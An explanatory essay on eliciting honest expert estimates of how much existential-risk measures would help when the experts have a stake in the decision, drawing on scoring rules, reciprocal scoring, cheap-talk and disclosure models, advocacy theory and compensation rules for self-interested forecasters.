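# Getting honest estimates of how much existential-risk measures would help, when those asked have a stake in the answer

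## What is being asked, and why the answers are hard to check

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Engineered pandemics, nuclear war and advanced artificial intelligence are among the candidates researchers discuss most. A government, charity or company that wants to lower such a risk has to choose among mitigation options, which are policies, programmes or safeguards that might lower it. The choice depends on how much each option would help. That can only be estimated, and the people who know enough to try often work for, fund, sell or campaign for one of the options.

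Suppose a foundation wants to lower the chance of a catastrophic pandemic. It is considering a network of laboratories that would test sewage for unfamiliar pathogens, and it asks eight biosecurity experts how much the network would reduce the risk. The foundation asks them because they all know far more about the subject than its staff do. Three of them would run the network if the foundation paid for it. A fourth has argued in public for years that the money should go to stricter controls on virus research.

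The foundation is the decision-maker, since it chooses after hearing the reports, and the experts are the reporters. A reporter's stake is whatever they gain or lose from the choice itself, apart from any reward for accuracy. Salaries and contracts are obvious stakes, but blame is one too. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) suggests that experts overestimate risks partly because failing to foresee a disaster hurts them more than raising a false alarm, though it presents this as the most likely explanation, not a measured result. All eight experts share the foundation's wish to survive a pandemic, which does no harm by itself. A stake becomes a problem when the reporter would prefer a different choice from the one the foundation would make if it knew everything the reporter knows.

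Researchers already put questions like the foundation's to experts. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people, which is far short of an existential disaster. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, reached certain levels of skill in biology. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the study, reports in its summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, that participants also estimated how the risk in 2028 would change under several mitigation scenarios. Other surveys do not ask which measures would work. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, asked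 272 experts what could go wrong and who should take responsibility.

### Measuring how much an option helps

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, list ten challenges for anyone who wants to run forecasting tournaments on existential risk, that is, contests in which people give probabilities for future events and the organisers score them. The fourth challenge is "Incentivizing True Reports About X-Risk Mitigation". Their answer begins with what to ask for. They want absolute risk mitigation: the probability of the catastrophe without the measure, minus its probability with the measure. (The equation they print has the two terms the other way round, which would give every helpful measure a negative value. Their wording is clearly what they intend.)

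The word "absolute" matters because a relative figure doesn't show how large the risk was to begin with. Two programmes might each halve a risk. If the first risk was 1 in 1,000, the absolute risk mitigation is 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. If the second was 1 in 100,000, it is 0.000005, or 1 in 200,000. Both programmes could be advertised as reducing a risk by 50%, but the first reduction is 100 times as large in absolute terms.

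The weakness of an absolute figure is that it depends on the baseline risk assumed. Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, record Karger's account of a 2022 tournament in which domain experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 3%. Superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-run questions, put it at around 0.3%. Two people who agreed that a safeguard would halve the risk would then estimate its benefit at 1.5 percentage points if they used the experts' baseline, or about 0.15 if they used the superforecasters'. Someone who wants a programme to look good can therefore inflate the figure as effectively by exaggerating the danger as by exaggerating what the programme does.

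Next comes cost. Karger and colleagues divide absolute risk mitigation by price, and call one policy more cost-effective than another if it buys more reduction per dollar. They then give an example in which that rule misleads. One policy costs $1 million and lowers the risk by 1 percentage point, a second costs $100 million and lowers it by 2, and a third costs $1 billion and lowers it by 5. Per million dollars that comes to 1 point, 0.02 points and 0.005 points, so the cheapest policy wins easily. But a decision-maker who can spend up to $100 million should take the $100 million policy, because it removes the most risk that the budget allows. (This assumes the foundation can pick only one, and that the $99 million it would save with the cheap policy could not buy another full point of reduction elsewhere.)

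The example also shows that a small slant can change a decision. Say the team behind the $100 million policy privately thinks it would lower the risk by 0.9 points. The foundation would pick the $1 million policy if the team reported that figure, but if the team reports 2, the foundation spends a hundred times as much for a slightly smaller reduction in risk.

### Paying for an accurate probability

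For ordinary forecasts there is a well-understood way to make honesty pay. A proper scoring rule is a formula for rewarding probability forecasts under which a reporter with no other stake expects most from stating their true belief. The best known is the quadratic or Brier score. Write *r* for the reported probability and *x* for what happened, with *x* = 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. The penalty is (*r* − *x*)². Someone who believes the probability is *q* therefore expects a penalty of

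*q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*r* − *q*)².

The reporter cannot change the first term on the right. The second is zero only when *r* = *q*, so reporting a number above or below *q* raises the expected penalty. *Foresight Arena* (2026), which uses the rule to score AI forecasting systems, also states that the expected penalty has a single minimum, at the true belief. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), a review of the mathematics, calls a rule with this property strictly proper.

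Suppose a foundation pays $10,000 times one minus the penalty, and a reporter believes there is a 10% chance of a serious outbreak next year. If she reports 10%, her expected penalty is 0.09 and her expected payment is $9,100. If she reports 20% to make the problem look more urgent, the penalty is 0.64 with probability 0.1 and 0.04 with probability 0.9. Her expected penalty rises to 0.10, and her expected payment falls by $100 to $9,000.

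Whether $100 is enough depends on what else she stands to gain or lose from her answer. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) points out that the standard theory implicitly assumes an expert who maximises expected utility, with that utility coming from the score. If reporting 20% gives her even a small extra chance of a $1 million grant, the score will not stop her from reporting it.

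The deterrent is weaker still for the tiny probabilities that existential risk involves. A reporter who believes a risk is 1 in 1,000 and reports double that adds only (0.001)², or one millionth, to the expected Brier penalty. At a million dollars per point, the expected loss is one dollar. For this reason, Karger and colleagues prefer the logarithmic rule, which pays the natural logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Under that rule, the same exaggeration costs about $307 on average at the same rate. However, the logarithmic rule has no floor. A forecaster who calls something impossible and then sees it happen gets a score of minus infinity, and no foundation can collect an infinite penalty.

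### Why no outcome settles the estimate

All of this assumes that somebody can eventually score the report against an outcome. With existential risk, the outcome may be decades away. The 2022 tournament asked about extinction by 2100, and few of its participants will live to learn how accurate they were. If extinction does occur, nobody will be left to pay or be paid for a correct forecast. Karger and colleagues suspect that the delay also lowers people's standards, since forecasters who will wait 10 or 20 years for feedback feel less accountable for what they say.

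Waiting to see what happens would not help much anyway, because the events are so rare. Karger gives Rodriguez and Harris the example of events that each have a one-in-a-billion chance. Almost certainly none of them happens, so it is hard to tell a forecaster who said 1% from one who said one in a million. The problem is nearly as bad with less extreme numbers. If a hundred independent dangers each had a true probability of 1 in 1,000, there would be a 90% chance that none occurred. If each had a probability of 1 in 100, that chance would still be 37%. Seeing none occur would therefore favour the lower estimate by a factor of only about two and a half, and there are not a hundred independent existential risks to observe.

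Estimates of what a measure would achieve have a further problem, which waiting longer or studying more dangers would not solve. They compare the probability of an outcome with the measure and without it, but we can observe only one of those cases. If the foundation funds the sewage network and no pandemic comes, the network may have prevented one, or it may have been useless and no pandemic was coming. What would have happened if the foundation had chosen differently is a counterfactual question. A drug company can address such a question by giving the drug to some patients and a placebo to others, but a measure that affects the whole world leaves no separate group for comparison.

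Asking for two conditional forecasts, one if a policy passes and one if it doesn't, fails to measure the policy's effect, even though the organiser can score the forecast for whichever case occurs. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) explains why, using the example of a government order to wear face masks during the COVID-19 pandemic. A mandate may lower deaths, but high deaths also make a mandate more likely. A forecaster who is sure that masks save lives can therefore correctly predict more deaths if the mandate passes than if it doesn't.

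An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. A severe wave and a mild wave are equally likely, and without a mandate they would kill 400,000 and 200,000 people. A mandate cuts deaths by 10% in either case. Politicians pass one 80% of the time in a severe wave and 20% of the time in a mild one. An honest and perfectly informed forecaster then expects 324,000 deaths if the mandate passes and 240,000 if it does not. Someone who took the difference as the mandate's effect would conclude that it kills 84,000 people, when it actually saves 30,000 on average. "Risk if the policy passes" reflects both the policy's effect and the conditions that make it likely to pass, while "risk because the policy passes" reflects only the effect.

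The 2021 paper's remedy is to ask what would happen if the government implemented the policy immediately, with everything else held equal. The forecaster no longer has to think about which circumstances would lead politicians to act. In another of its examples, forecasters give two estimates of the chance that a pandemic kills more than a million people in 2023, one as things stand and one assuming that the United States immediately doubles its funding of the World Health Organization. The difference between the two is the estimated effect. Karger and colleagues recommend the same approach for existential risk and give a second reason for it. A steep carbon tax might work very well and still look useless in a conventional forecast, because the forecaster expects it to pass only after Florida is under water.

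The estimated benefit of a policy depends on the baseline. Karger and colleagues note that a forecast of how things stand already includes some chance that the government adopts the policy anyway. In the invented mask example, that forecast is 282,000 deaths, against 270,000 with an immediate mandate, so the estimated benefit would be 12,000 lives saved rather than 30,000. They suggest possibly adding a third question, which asks for the outcome if the government does not implement the policy immediately. If another donor might pay for the sewage network anyway, the smaller estimate is closer to what a foundation's own money would achieve, while the larger one is closer to what the network is worth.

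A question about immediate implementation can never resolve because, as Karger and colleagues acknowledge, immediate implementation is "an obvious impossibility". The ordinary conditional question was the wrong one to ask, but an organiser could at least score half of it. Here a proper scoring rule can't be used because there is no outcome to score against. Karger and colleagues therefore use reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting the median forecast of a separate group of accurate forecasters. They also propose putting the question to teams of "truth-seeking forecasters", a description that the foundation's eight experts may or may not fit.

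### Four ways a report can go wrong

The simplest failure is lying, where someone believes one number and reports another. People may lie for reasons other than greed. If officials ignore any danger with a probability below 1%, a worried scientist who believes the probability is 0.3% has a reason to say 1%, and she may feel that the stakes excuse her. Karger and colleagues predict that people who think a catastrophe is imminent will be the most willing to overestimate and to insist that the overestimate is sincere, but they have not tested this. They advise teaching officials to take small probabilities seriously rather than altering the forecasts. Payment addresses lying more directly than it does other failures, because the liar already has an honest estimate and needs only a reason to report it.

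A reporter can also mislead without stating anything false. The team behind the sewage network might describe the three trials in which it caught a pathogen early and leave out the five in which it did not. Paying for accuracy rewards the team for stating an accurate probability, not for disclosing the other trials, so it helps only if the foundation relies on that probability rather than on its own reading of the selected evidence.

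A stake in the answer can also bias what people sincerely believe. The political scientist Robert Jervis writes in *How Statesmen Think* that the reasons people give for many of their beliefs are sincere, but are "stories we tell ourselves as well as others". For example, someone might favour a military intervention because of economic or political interests without being aware of it, since strong social norms put national security first. Jonathan Baron's *Belief-Overkill in Political Judgments* (2009) describes one way this could happen, in which a person looks for reasons on only one side, then treats what she found as though the search had been fair. An expert who has given ten years to a programme could easily do the same. Paying her to report her true belief would not help, because she is already reporting it. A large enough reward might make her search harder for evidence on the other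 side, but the mathematics of scoring rules does not guarantee that.

The last failure is letting values influence an estimate of fact, which can happen even when people have no personal stake in the answer. Jervis used the term "belief overkill" in 1976, and Karger and colleagues cite him for what they call "belief system overkill", the habit of mixing fact and value in policy debates. His example, quoted by Baron, is the debate over banning nuclear weapons tests. Supporters of a ban believed that tests endangered health, that they would not lead to much better weapons and that they raised international tension. Opponents usually took the opposite view on all three. The health effects of fallout have no connection with the military value of a test, so there is no reason for opinions on the two to go together unless people first choose a side and then adjust their beliefs to fit it.

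Baron looked for the same habit in an experiment with 171 people. They compared pairs of invented election candidates who differed on one moral issue, such as abortion, and one non-moral issue, such as income tax, and said which candidate each issue favoured. Their views on the moral issue slightly affected their judgment of the non-moral one, by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale for each point of difference. The effect in the other direction was about a hundredth of a point and on the edge of statistical significance. Because the choices were hypothetical and nobody's career depended on them, the experiment is better evidence that the habit exists than of how strong it is among professionals defending their own work.

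Caution is probably the value that most often biases estimates of existential risk. Someone giving an estimate who thinks it far worse to miss a danger than to raise a false alarm may round every risk up. *Time preference effects in forecasting* argues that cautious decision-makers don't need inflated numbers, because they can take an unbiased estimate and still choose the safe course. Karger and colleagues agree, and would keep a "methodological firewall" between accuracy and advocacy, with forecasters supplying unbiased probabilities and decision-makers then applying as much caution as they like.

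To find values that have already affected the estimates, they suggest checks for logical consistency. One of their examples describes a $10 billion-a-year asteroid monitoring system in two ways, first as a programme that society already pays for and then as one new option among many. The system would save the same number of lives either way, so if a reporter's estimate changes with the description, it depends on something other than the facts. They do not expect such checks to catch everything, and they concede that rankings of policies will always mix probability and value in ways that are hard to separate.

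## Theory: what can be learned from interested advisers without paying them

Consistency checks may show that an estimate is slanted without showing what the honest figure would be. If the foundation also cannot pay for accuracy, it can only listen to its experts, allow for what each of them wants, and decide. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s. Most of their models have one or two advisers with a stake in the answer, and a decision-maker who knows which way each adviser leans but not how well the measure works.

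### Advice that nobody can check

Cheap talk is advice that the adviser loses nothing by giving and the listener cannot check. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much of it a sensible listener can believe. In the usual textbook version, a measure's true effectiveness is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only the adviser knows the figure. After hearing him, the decision-maker picks a rating and acts on it. She wants the rating to match the truth, while he wants it to exceed the truth by an amount *b*, his bias. Each loses the square of the distance between the rating chosen and the one they wanted, and both know *b*.

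Let *b* be 0.1. If she took every report at face value, an adviser who knew that the truth was 0.4 would say 0.5 and get the rating he wanted. Knowing this, she would subtract 0.1 from whatever he said. He would then say 0.6, she would subtract 0.2, and so on, so she has no reason to believe any precise number he gives.

A vague report can still be credible, though. Suppose he says "low" for any value below 0.3 and "high" for any value above it. The values below 0.3 average 0.15 and those above it average 0.65, so she acts on 0.15 when she hears "low" and on 0.65 when she hears "high". An adviser whose measure is worth exactly 0.3 wants a rating of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both 0.15 and 0.65, so he doesn't care which word he uses. At 0.29 he would want 0.39, which is nearer to 0.15, and would say "low". At 0.31 he would say "high". Neither person gains by behaving differently, which economists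 call an equilibrium.

A third word would not survive. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of a game theory course at MIT, derives the condition for the adviser to be indifferent at each boundary, and it makes every interval longer than the one below it by 4*b*. With *b* at 0.1, three intervals would have to measure at least 0, 0.4 and 0.8, which don't fit between 0 and 1. A smaller bias of 0.02 leaves room for five intervals. A larger one shrinks the "low" interval until, at 0.25, it disappears. From there on the adviser conveys nothing at all. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected the original proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem stands.)

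So an adviser with a known bias of 0.1 who reports "0.62" tells the decision-maker only that the figure is above 0.3. Without advice, she would always choose 0.5, and her expected squared error would be 0.083. Advice that only distinguishes "low" from "high" still reduces that error to 0.031. "Low" is the more precise of the two reports, so an advocate who concedes that his measure does little gives more information than one who praises it. Her distrust also hurts the adviser, whose expected loss is 0.041 but would be 0.01 if he could commit to telling the truth.

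These figures are upper limits, and there is always another equilibrium in which he says anything he likes and she ignores him. Wolitzky gives a reason, from work by Chen, Kartik and Sobel, to expect a better outcome. If she ignored everyone, she would rate a worthless measure at 0.5. Even its advocate wants only 0.1, so he would rather admit that it is worthless. She has good reason to believe the admission, since everybody knows that he leans upwards.

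More conversation helps only a little. Wolitzky describes a scheme by Krishna and Morgan in which the adviser first says whether the measure's value is above 0.2. A lottery then gives him a 5/9 chance of going on to say whether it is above 0.4. The risk that the conversation will end too early makes advisers with weak measures more willing to admit it. The scheme reduces the expected squared error from 0.031 to 0.030, and at this level of bias even a trusted go-between who could garble the messages would do no better. Letting the adviser choose the rating, up to a cap of 0.9, would reduce the error to about 0.009. But she would have to commit to accepting his choice, and once he had chosen 0.6, she would know that the truth was 0.5 and want to overrule him.

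All of this assumes an adviser who wants a bit more than the truth warrants. But the sewage-testing team may want the grant whatever the truth is. Its advice on a single yes-or-no decision would then be useless, because it would recommend "yes" in every case.

An adviser with a stake in the answer may still be able to rank options honestly. Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in an example Wolitzky retells, imagine a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. Because the seller wants a sale but doesn't mind which good he sells, he can say truthfully which is better, and the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The foundation could likewise ask the team which of two network designs would catch more pathogens, provided the team would be equally happy to run either. Wolitzky questions how robust this is, since even a slight private preference for one option could decide the answer.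 The foundation also can't learn from the ranking whether either design is worth the money.

Uncertainty about the adviser's motives causes a separate loss of information. Suppose a measure is equally likely to work or not, and the adviser is equally likely to be honest or to say "it works" regardless. When the foundation hears "it works", the chance that it does is only two in three. An honest expert with a good measure cannot say anything to raise that chance, because a dishonest one would say the same thing.

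### Evidence that advisers can show or withhold

Experts can often support their claims with evidence, such as trial results, data or a working prototype. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik divides most of the theory into cheap talk and models of "verifiable disclosure", in which an adviser can withhold information but cannot lie. He traces the disclosure models to 1981 work by Grossman and by Milgrom. Their results are far more encouraging, at least in theory. In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), a buyer who knows that a seller is withholding information about a product assumes that it is unfavourable.

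The argument is called unravelling, and the team with the eight trials illustrates it. Suppose the foundation knows there were eight trials and the team can prove each success. A team with eight successes will show all eight, so anyone who shows fewer must have had at least one failure. A team with seven successes then gains nothing by hiding one, since the foundation would confuse it with teams that did worse, so it shows all seven. The same reasoning applies to six, and so on down. When the team shows three successes and says nothing about the other five trials, the foundation concludes that those five failed, and so learns the result of every trial without paying the team for candour.

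Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, find that a single interested adviser may be enough if the listener reasons strategically, knows which facts matter and knows what the adviser wants. These are heavy demands, and laboratory experiments suggest that people are often not suspicious enough when an adviser stays silent.

The unravelling argument fails when the listener is unsure what the adviser knows, as Hummel, Morgan and Stocken show in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*. In an invented example, the team has either run one large study, whose result could be anything from 0 to 1, or run none, and the foundation thinks the two equally likely. The team may be silent because it has no study, so the foundation cannot assume the worst. In equilibrium the team publishes any result above about 0.41 and withholds the rest, and the foundation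 rates every silent team at 0.41, including one that knows its network scored 0.05. Even if the foundation were 90% sure that a study existed, the team could still safely hide any result below 0.24.

A funder can narrow this gap by requiring experts to report each trial before it begins. It can't do the same for reasons and arguments, since nobody keeps a register of everything an expert has thought of. An expert who admits something against their own interest may still be withholding other things. Dziuda, in *Strategic Argumentation*, looks to experts' own interests to explain why even biased ones volunteer some unfavourable facts. She mentions an advertisement for database software which admitted that the product cost more than its competitors and handled errors worse. A grant applicant may therefore list a few weaknesses in a proposal to make it more persuasive.

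Experts on existential risk can have another innocent reason to stay silent. A biologist might decline to explain why she thinks an engineered pandemic is likely because the explanation would help someone cause one. If the foundation treats her silence as proof that she has no case, it will penalise responsible people. But if it excuses her, an expert with no case can claim the same excuse.

An adviser can show evidence for only part of a mitigation estimate. The team can document how often its network detected a pathogen that researchers had planted, but not the yearly chance of an extinction-level pandemic or how governments would respond to an early warning. Absolute risk mitigation depends on all three. Unravelling may lead the team to disclose the detection rate, but its claims about the other two are closer to cheap talk, and it can inflate them to offset a low detection rate.

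### Consulting people who disagree

Lawyers and journalists would probably say that the foundation should hear from the other side. Milgrom and Roberts largely agree when advisers can prove their evidence, but only if the two sides want sufficiently different things. The sewage team will not mention its five failed trials, but a rival who wants the same money will if he knows about them, and then the foundation doesn't have to work out what the team's silence means. Competition alone is not enough, because three groups competing fiercely to run the network would still have no reason to say that sewage testing doesn't work.

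The direction of bias matters for cheap talk too. In *A model of expertise* (2001), Krishna and Morgan model a decision-maker who consults two well-informed experts one after the other. Consulting the second expert always helps if the two are biased in opposite directions, and never helps if they are biased in the same direction. Even with opposite biases, a single round of advice doesn't reveal the whole truth, but a longer debate with a chance of rebuttal may.

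Timing matters a great deal when advisers lean the same way. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, show that full honesty is always possible if the advisers report simultaneously. The foundation believes whichever report is less favourable. If the truth is 0.5 and one adviser says 0.6, the foundation acts on the other's 0.5, so exaggerating alone achieves nothing. But both advisers in this model know the exact truth, and the rule works only if each expects the other to be honest. If both agree to say 0.6, they get what they want. Experts in a small field can coordinate like this with little or no explicit agreement, because they attend the same workshops and read each other's drafts.

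When two advisers are biased in opposite directions about a single number, economists can also construct equilibria in which both tell the truth, but these tend to rely on threats. In the simplest kind, which Wolitzky calls "shoot the senders", if the two reports differ, the decision-maker adopts some extreme belief and takes an action that both advisers hate. Battaglini (1999), in a working version of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, objects that such equilibria fail if there is even a tiny chance that an adviser has made an honest mistake. That objection is decisive for existential risk, because no sensible decision-maker would take a disagreement about, say, the chance that AI causes human extinction as proof that somebody lied. Experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament differed tenfold on that chance.

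Battaglini (2002) shows a more attractive solution for decisions that involve more than one question. Two advisers can usually reveal everything they know, however extreme their preferences, so long as their biases are in neither the same nor opposite directions. The decision-maker listens to each adviser only on matters where that adviser's interests match her own. Ambrus and Takahashi illustrate this with a budget for education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants too much spent on education, and a right-wing analyst wants too much spent on the military. The policymaker uses the right-wing analyst's report to set education spending and the left-wing analyst's report to set military spending, and healthcare gets the remainder. Neither analyst can affect spending on the item he favours too much, so neither has a reason to lie about the item his report settles.

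This is very different from ordinary lobbying. Battaglini's own example is the 1977 debate over the Clean Air Act in the US House of Representatives. He quotes the political economist David Austen-Smith, who says that supporters of tighter regulation talked about health and the environment and almost ignored economics, while their opponents talked almost entirely about economics, especially jobs in the car industry. Each side spoke about the subject it felt most strongly about. The House may well have learned a good deal from both, but the foundation would have to do something less natural and ask the sewage team how well controls on virus research work, and the campaigner for controls how well sewage testing works.

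Ambrus and Takahashi then show why a fixed budget can make this arrangement fail. Spending on each item can't fall below zero, and the total can't exceed the money available. The two reports may therefore call for more than the whole budget. The policymaker then knows that at least one analyst has misreported, but not which one, and she must still allocate the money. If the biases are large and point in sufficiently different directions, no allocation deters both analysts from misreporting, so full honesty is impossible. A foundation that divides a fixed sum among rival measures is in the same position. A single extremely biased adviser on a single question conveys nothing, but Ambrus and Takahashi also show that two advisers whose biases are not exactly opposed can, under mild conditions, always convey some information, even when both are extremely biased.

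*A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise*, a later paper, complicates the advice to seek out opponents. It considers a decision-maker who can commit in advance to how she will use two experts' advice. She does better when the experts have equal biases than when they have opposite ones, and she can gain from keeping an element of surprise in her rule. The case for opposed advisers is therefore strongest when the decision-maker is free to change her mind after hearing them. Most foundations and governments are, but a funder with a binding procedure might reasonably prefer advisers with equal biases.

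Asking more people does not always help. Thordal-Le Quement models a decision-maker who pays to consult experts one at a time, without knowing which are unbiased and which want the highest rating they can get. A biased expert does best by imitating an unbiased one, because a plausible answer discourages the decision-maker from asking anyone else. She can therefore end up worse off when there are more experts to ask, when each is more likely to be unbiased, or when consulting them becomes cheaper.

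For mitigation estimates, the main obstacle is probably that advisers who oppose each other on one part of the answer agree on another. Among the foundation's eight experts, the campaigner for research controls has every reason to find fault with the sewage network but none to say that pandemics are unlikely, because that would weaken the case for his own cause too. If all eight overstate the danger, every measure will look better than it is, even if they argue fairly about which one works best. They may all overstate it honestly, because people who think a danger is small seldom spend a career on it.

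An adviser who would dispute the baseline would have to come from outside the field. This could be someone who works on a different risk and wants the money for that, or a generalist with no programme to defend. Either would know less about pathogens than a specialist, whereas the models above mostly assume that both advisers know everything. Generalists and specialists argued about such figures in the 2022 tournament, and neither group persuaded the other much.

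### The case for paid advocates

Most of these models assume that the advisers already know the answer. With existential risk, somebody usually has to do the research first, and a stake in the decision affects how much they do. Pei (2015), in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, changes the Crawford and Sobel model so that learning takes the adviser effort. She then reports everything she has found, because she would not put effort into distinguishing two cases that she meant to describe in the same words. The foundation gets an honest report of an investigation that she has cut short to suit herself.

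Deimen and Szalay (2017) model an expert who chooses what to learn about and whose ideal decision only partly coincides with the decision-maker's. If she leaves the decision to him, he studies which decision would suit him best. If she keeps the decision and asks for advice, she will discount advice based on such research. In some circumstances this pushes him to investigate questions equally useful to both of them, and then asking for advice works better than handing over the decision. This qualifies the earlier good result from letting an adviser choose his own rating up to a cap, because that adviser gained his knowledge without effort and had no choice about what to know.

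The foundation could hire a neutral investigator to look at both sides, but Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) explain in *Advocates* why this can fail. They assume that the employer can base rewards on its final decision, but not on how hard people searched. The current plan stays in place unless someone finds evidence for changing it in one direction and no evidence on the other side cancels it out.

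Suppose the foundation already spends a moderate sum on sewage testing. Anyone who looks for evidence for expanding the programme has a 50% chance of finding it, and the same is true of evidence for closing it. The foundation hires one investigator and promises her a bonus if her work leads to a change. She looks for evidence for expansion and finds some, which is enough to earn the bonus. If she then looked for evidence for closing the programme, she would have a 50% chance of finding something that cancels her first discovery and loses her the bonus, so she stops. Paying her when the plan stays the same is no better, since she could earn that money without investigating at all.

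Now the foundation hires two people and promises a bonus to one if it expands the programme and to the other if it closes it. Neither can earn a bonus without searching, but searching gives each a one-in-four chance, which is the 50% chance of finding something multiplied by the 50% chance that the other finds nothing. If the bonus is large enough to make that chance worth the work, both search, and the foundation gets both halves of the evidence because each person has a stake in a different decision.

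People who already care about the outcome may even do this work for less. *Partisan Advocates* extends the theory to contracts that reward people for the information they supply as well as for the decision that follows. Even then, partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents, especially as advocates, and the decision-maker prefers partisan advocacy to the other arrangements the paper considers. On this view, the sewage team's enthusiasm saves the foundation money, as long as someone equally keen is arguing the other side.

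That proviso is hard to meet. The sewage team has an organisation, a reputation and perhaps a decade of data. An opponent whom the foundation hires for three months has none of these, so the foundation may hear one strong case and one weak one and mistake the advocates' unequal resources for a difference in the evidence. Advocates also hide what hurts their case, and the system relies on the opponent to find it. Advocacy is a real safeguard if the opponent has a 50% chance of discovering a failed trial that the team has hidden, but at 5%, which seems more realistic for a subject with few studies and much private judgment, the failure nearly always stays hidden. Finally, the theory is about discovering evidence. Two advocates can produce more facts about detection rates, but their claims about the probability of extinction are still cheap talk.

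An adviser who expects to be consulted again has another reason for restraint. *A Theory of Advocates* describes a planner who takes advice from the same biased advocate over a series of important decisions. Each time, she learns something about how accurate his recommendations are, which weakens his incentive to distort them. The foundation could similarly record the sewage team's forecasts of costs, detection rates and delays, and compare them with what happened. A team that expects to apply again has reason to make those forecasts carefully, but much less reason to be careful about how far the network lowers the risk of extinction, because no later round will show that it was wrong.

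## Theory: paying the reporter by results

If someone will later check a forecast, a funder can also pay the forecaster for accuracy using a proper scoring rule. But at ordinary rates, the payment is usually too small to outweigh the forecaster's stake in the decision.

Suppose a foundation is considering buying a $10 million stockpile of drugs against a new strain of influenza. It values the lives the drugs would save in an outbreak at $100 million, so it will buy the stockpile if the chance of an outbreak within two years is at least 10%. The drugs would treat the sick but would not affect whether an outbreak begins, and everyone will know whether one does. The foundation asks an expert for the chance of an outbreak. She believes it is 6%, but she will earn $50,000 for managing the stockpile if the foundation buys it.

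The foundation pays her *k* dollars times one minus the squared error, which is a quadratic score. Reporting 10% instead of 6% earns her $50,000 but lowers her expected payment from the foundation by *k* × 0.04², or 0.0016*k*. She therefore earns more by reporting honestly only if *k* is above $31.25 million. At that value of *k*, an honest report would earn her about $29.5 million on average, nearly three times the price of the drugs. The foundation could recover most of this by charging her a fixed fee. But she would still receive $27.5 million less if an outbreak happened than if it didn't, and few experts could sign such a contract.

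Raising *k* further deters more experts from exaggerating, but never all of them. An expert who believes 9% has to exaggerate by only one point, and stopping her takes a *k* of $500 million. For an expert who believes 9.9%, it takes $50 billion. These smaller lies waste less money, though. Buying the stockpile when the true chance is 6% wastes $4 million on average, compared with $1 million when it is 9%.

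### Cancelling the stake

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, proposes a payment that cancels the expert's stake instead of one large enough to outweigh it. He adds her gain from the decision to the payment she receives and calls the total her net score. She has no reason to lie if the net score behaves like a proper scoring rule. Boutilier proves that a payment achieves this only if it equals some proper score minus her gain from the decision actually made. He calls such a payment a compensation rule.

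In the example, the foundation could pay the expert a proper score and charge her $50,000 if it bought the drugs. Adding $50,000 to her payment in both cases wouldn't change her incentives, so the foundation could instead pay her the score plus $50,000 if it didn't buy and only the score if it did. Either way, she would end up with the score plus $50,000, because the purchase itself is worth $50,000 to her. Even a *k* of $10,000 then makes honesty her best choice, since the lie would cost her $16 and gain her nothing.

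Charging the expert is cheaper, but she may refuse to take part. If she expects the foundation to buy the drugs anyway, she would rather say nothing than pay $50,000 for the chance to earn a small score. Boutilier shows that if no expert is to do better by staying away, the cheapest rule is to pay each one the difference between what her preferred decision would be worth to her and what the actual decision is worth to her. That payment alone leaves her indifferent between lying and telling the truth, and the added score gives her a reason to be honest. A charge may still work for people who have to answer, such as the foundation's own employees.

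Boutilier advises decision-makers to choose experts whose interests roughly match their own, or whose stakes are small compared with what the decision-maker could lose. By that standard, $50,000 is a reasonable price for avoiding a $4 million mistake. But the payment would look odd in a foundation's accounts, and paying people when their programmes are rejected may encourage them to submit programmes designed to be rejected.

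The foundation doesn't have to reveal its 10% threshold for this to work. It can announce the score, promise to adjust for the decision afterwards, and let the expert check what it decided. Keeping the threshold secret works much less well without that adjustment. Suppose she thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 5% and 15%. Each extra percentage point in her report then raises the chance of a purchase by 10 percentage points, which is worth $5,000 to her. Even with *k* at $31.25 million, she does best by reporting 6.8% rather than her true estimate of 6%.

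### When the funder misjudges the stake

A compensation rule requires the foundation to know what the expert stands to gain. If it pays her $50,000 when it decides not to buy the stockpile, but she would earn $55,000 from a purchase, she still has $5,000 to gain by exaggerating. With *k* at $1 million, a lie of *d* costs her $1 million × *d*², which is less than $5,000 if *d* is below about 7 percentage points. An expert who believed the chance of an outbreak was 3% would therefore report 10%, and the foundation would lose $7 million on average because it had misjudged her stake by $5,000.

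Her report can also be too low. If the stockpile is worth only $45,000 to her, a refusal leaves her $5,000 better off. She could then believe the chance is as high as 17% and still report just under 10%.

Boutilier shows more generally that if the foundation knows each of the expert's possible gains to within a range of δ dollars, she can never gain more than 2δ by misreporting. The limit falls to δ if the foundation picks its estimates from the same point in every range, such as the middle. With the quadratic score used here, the largest profitable misreport is then √(δ/*k*), the 7 points above. If the estimates come from different points in the ranges, it is √(2δ/*k*), or 10 points.

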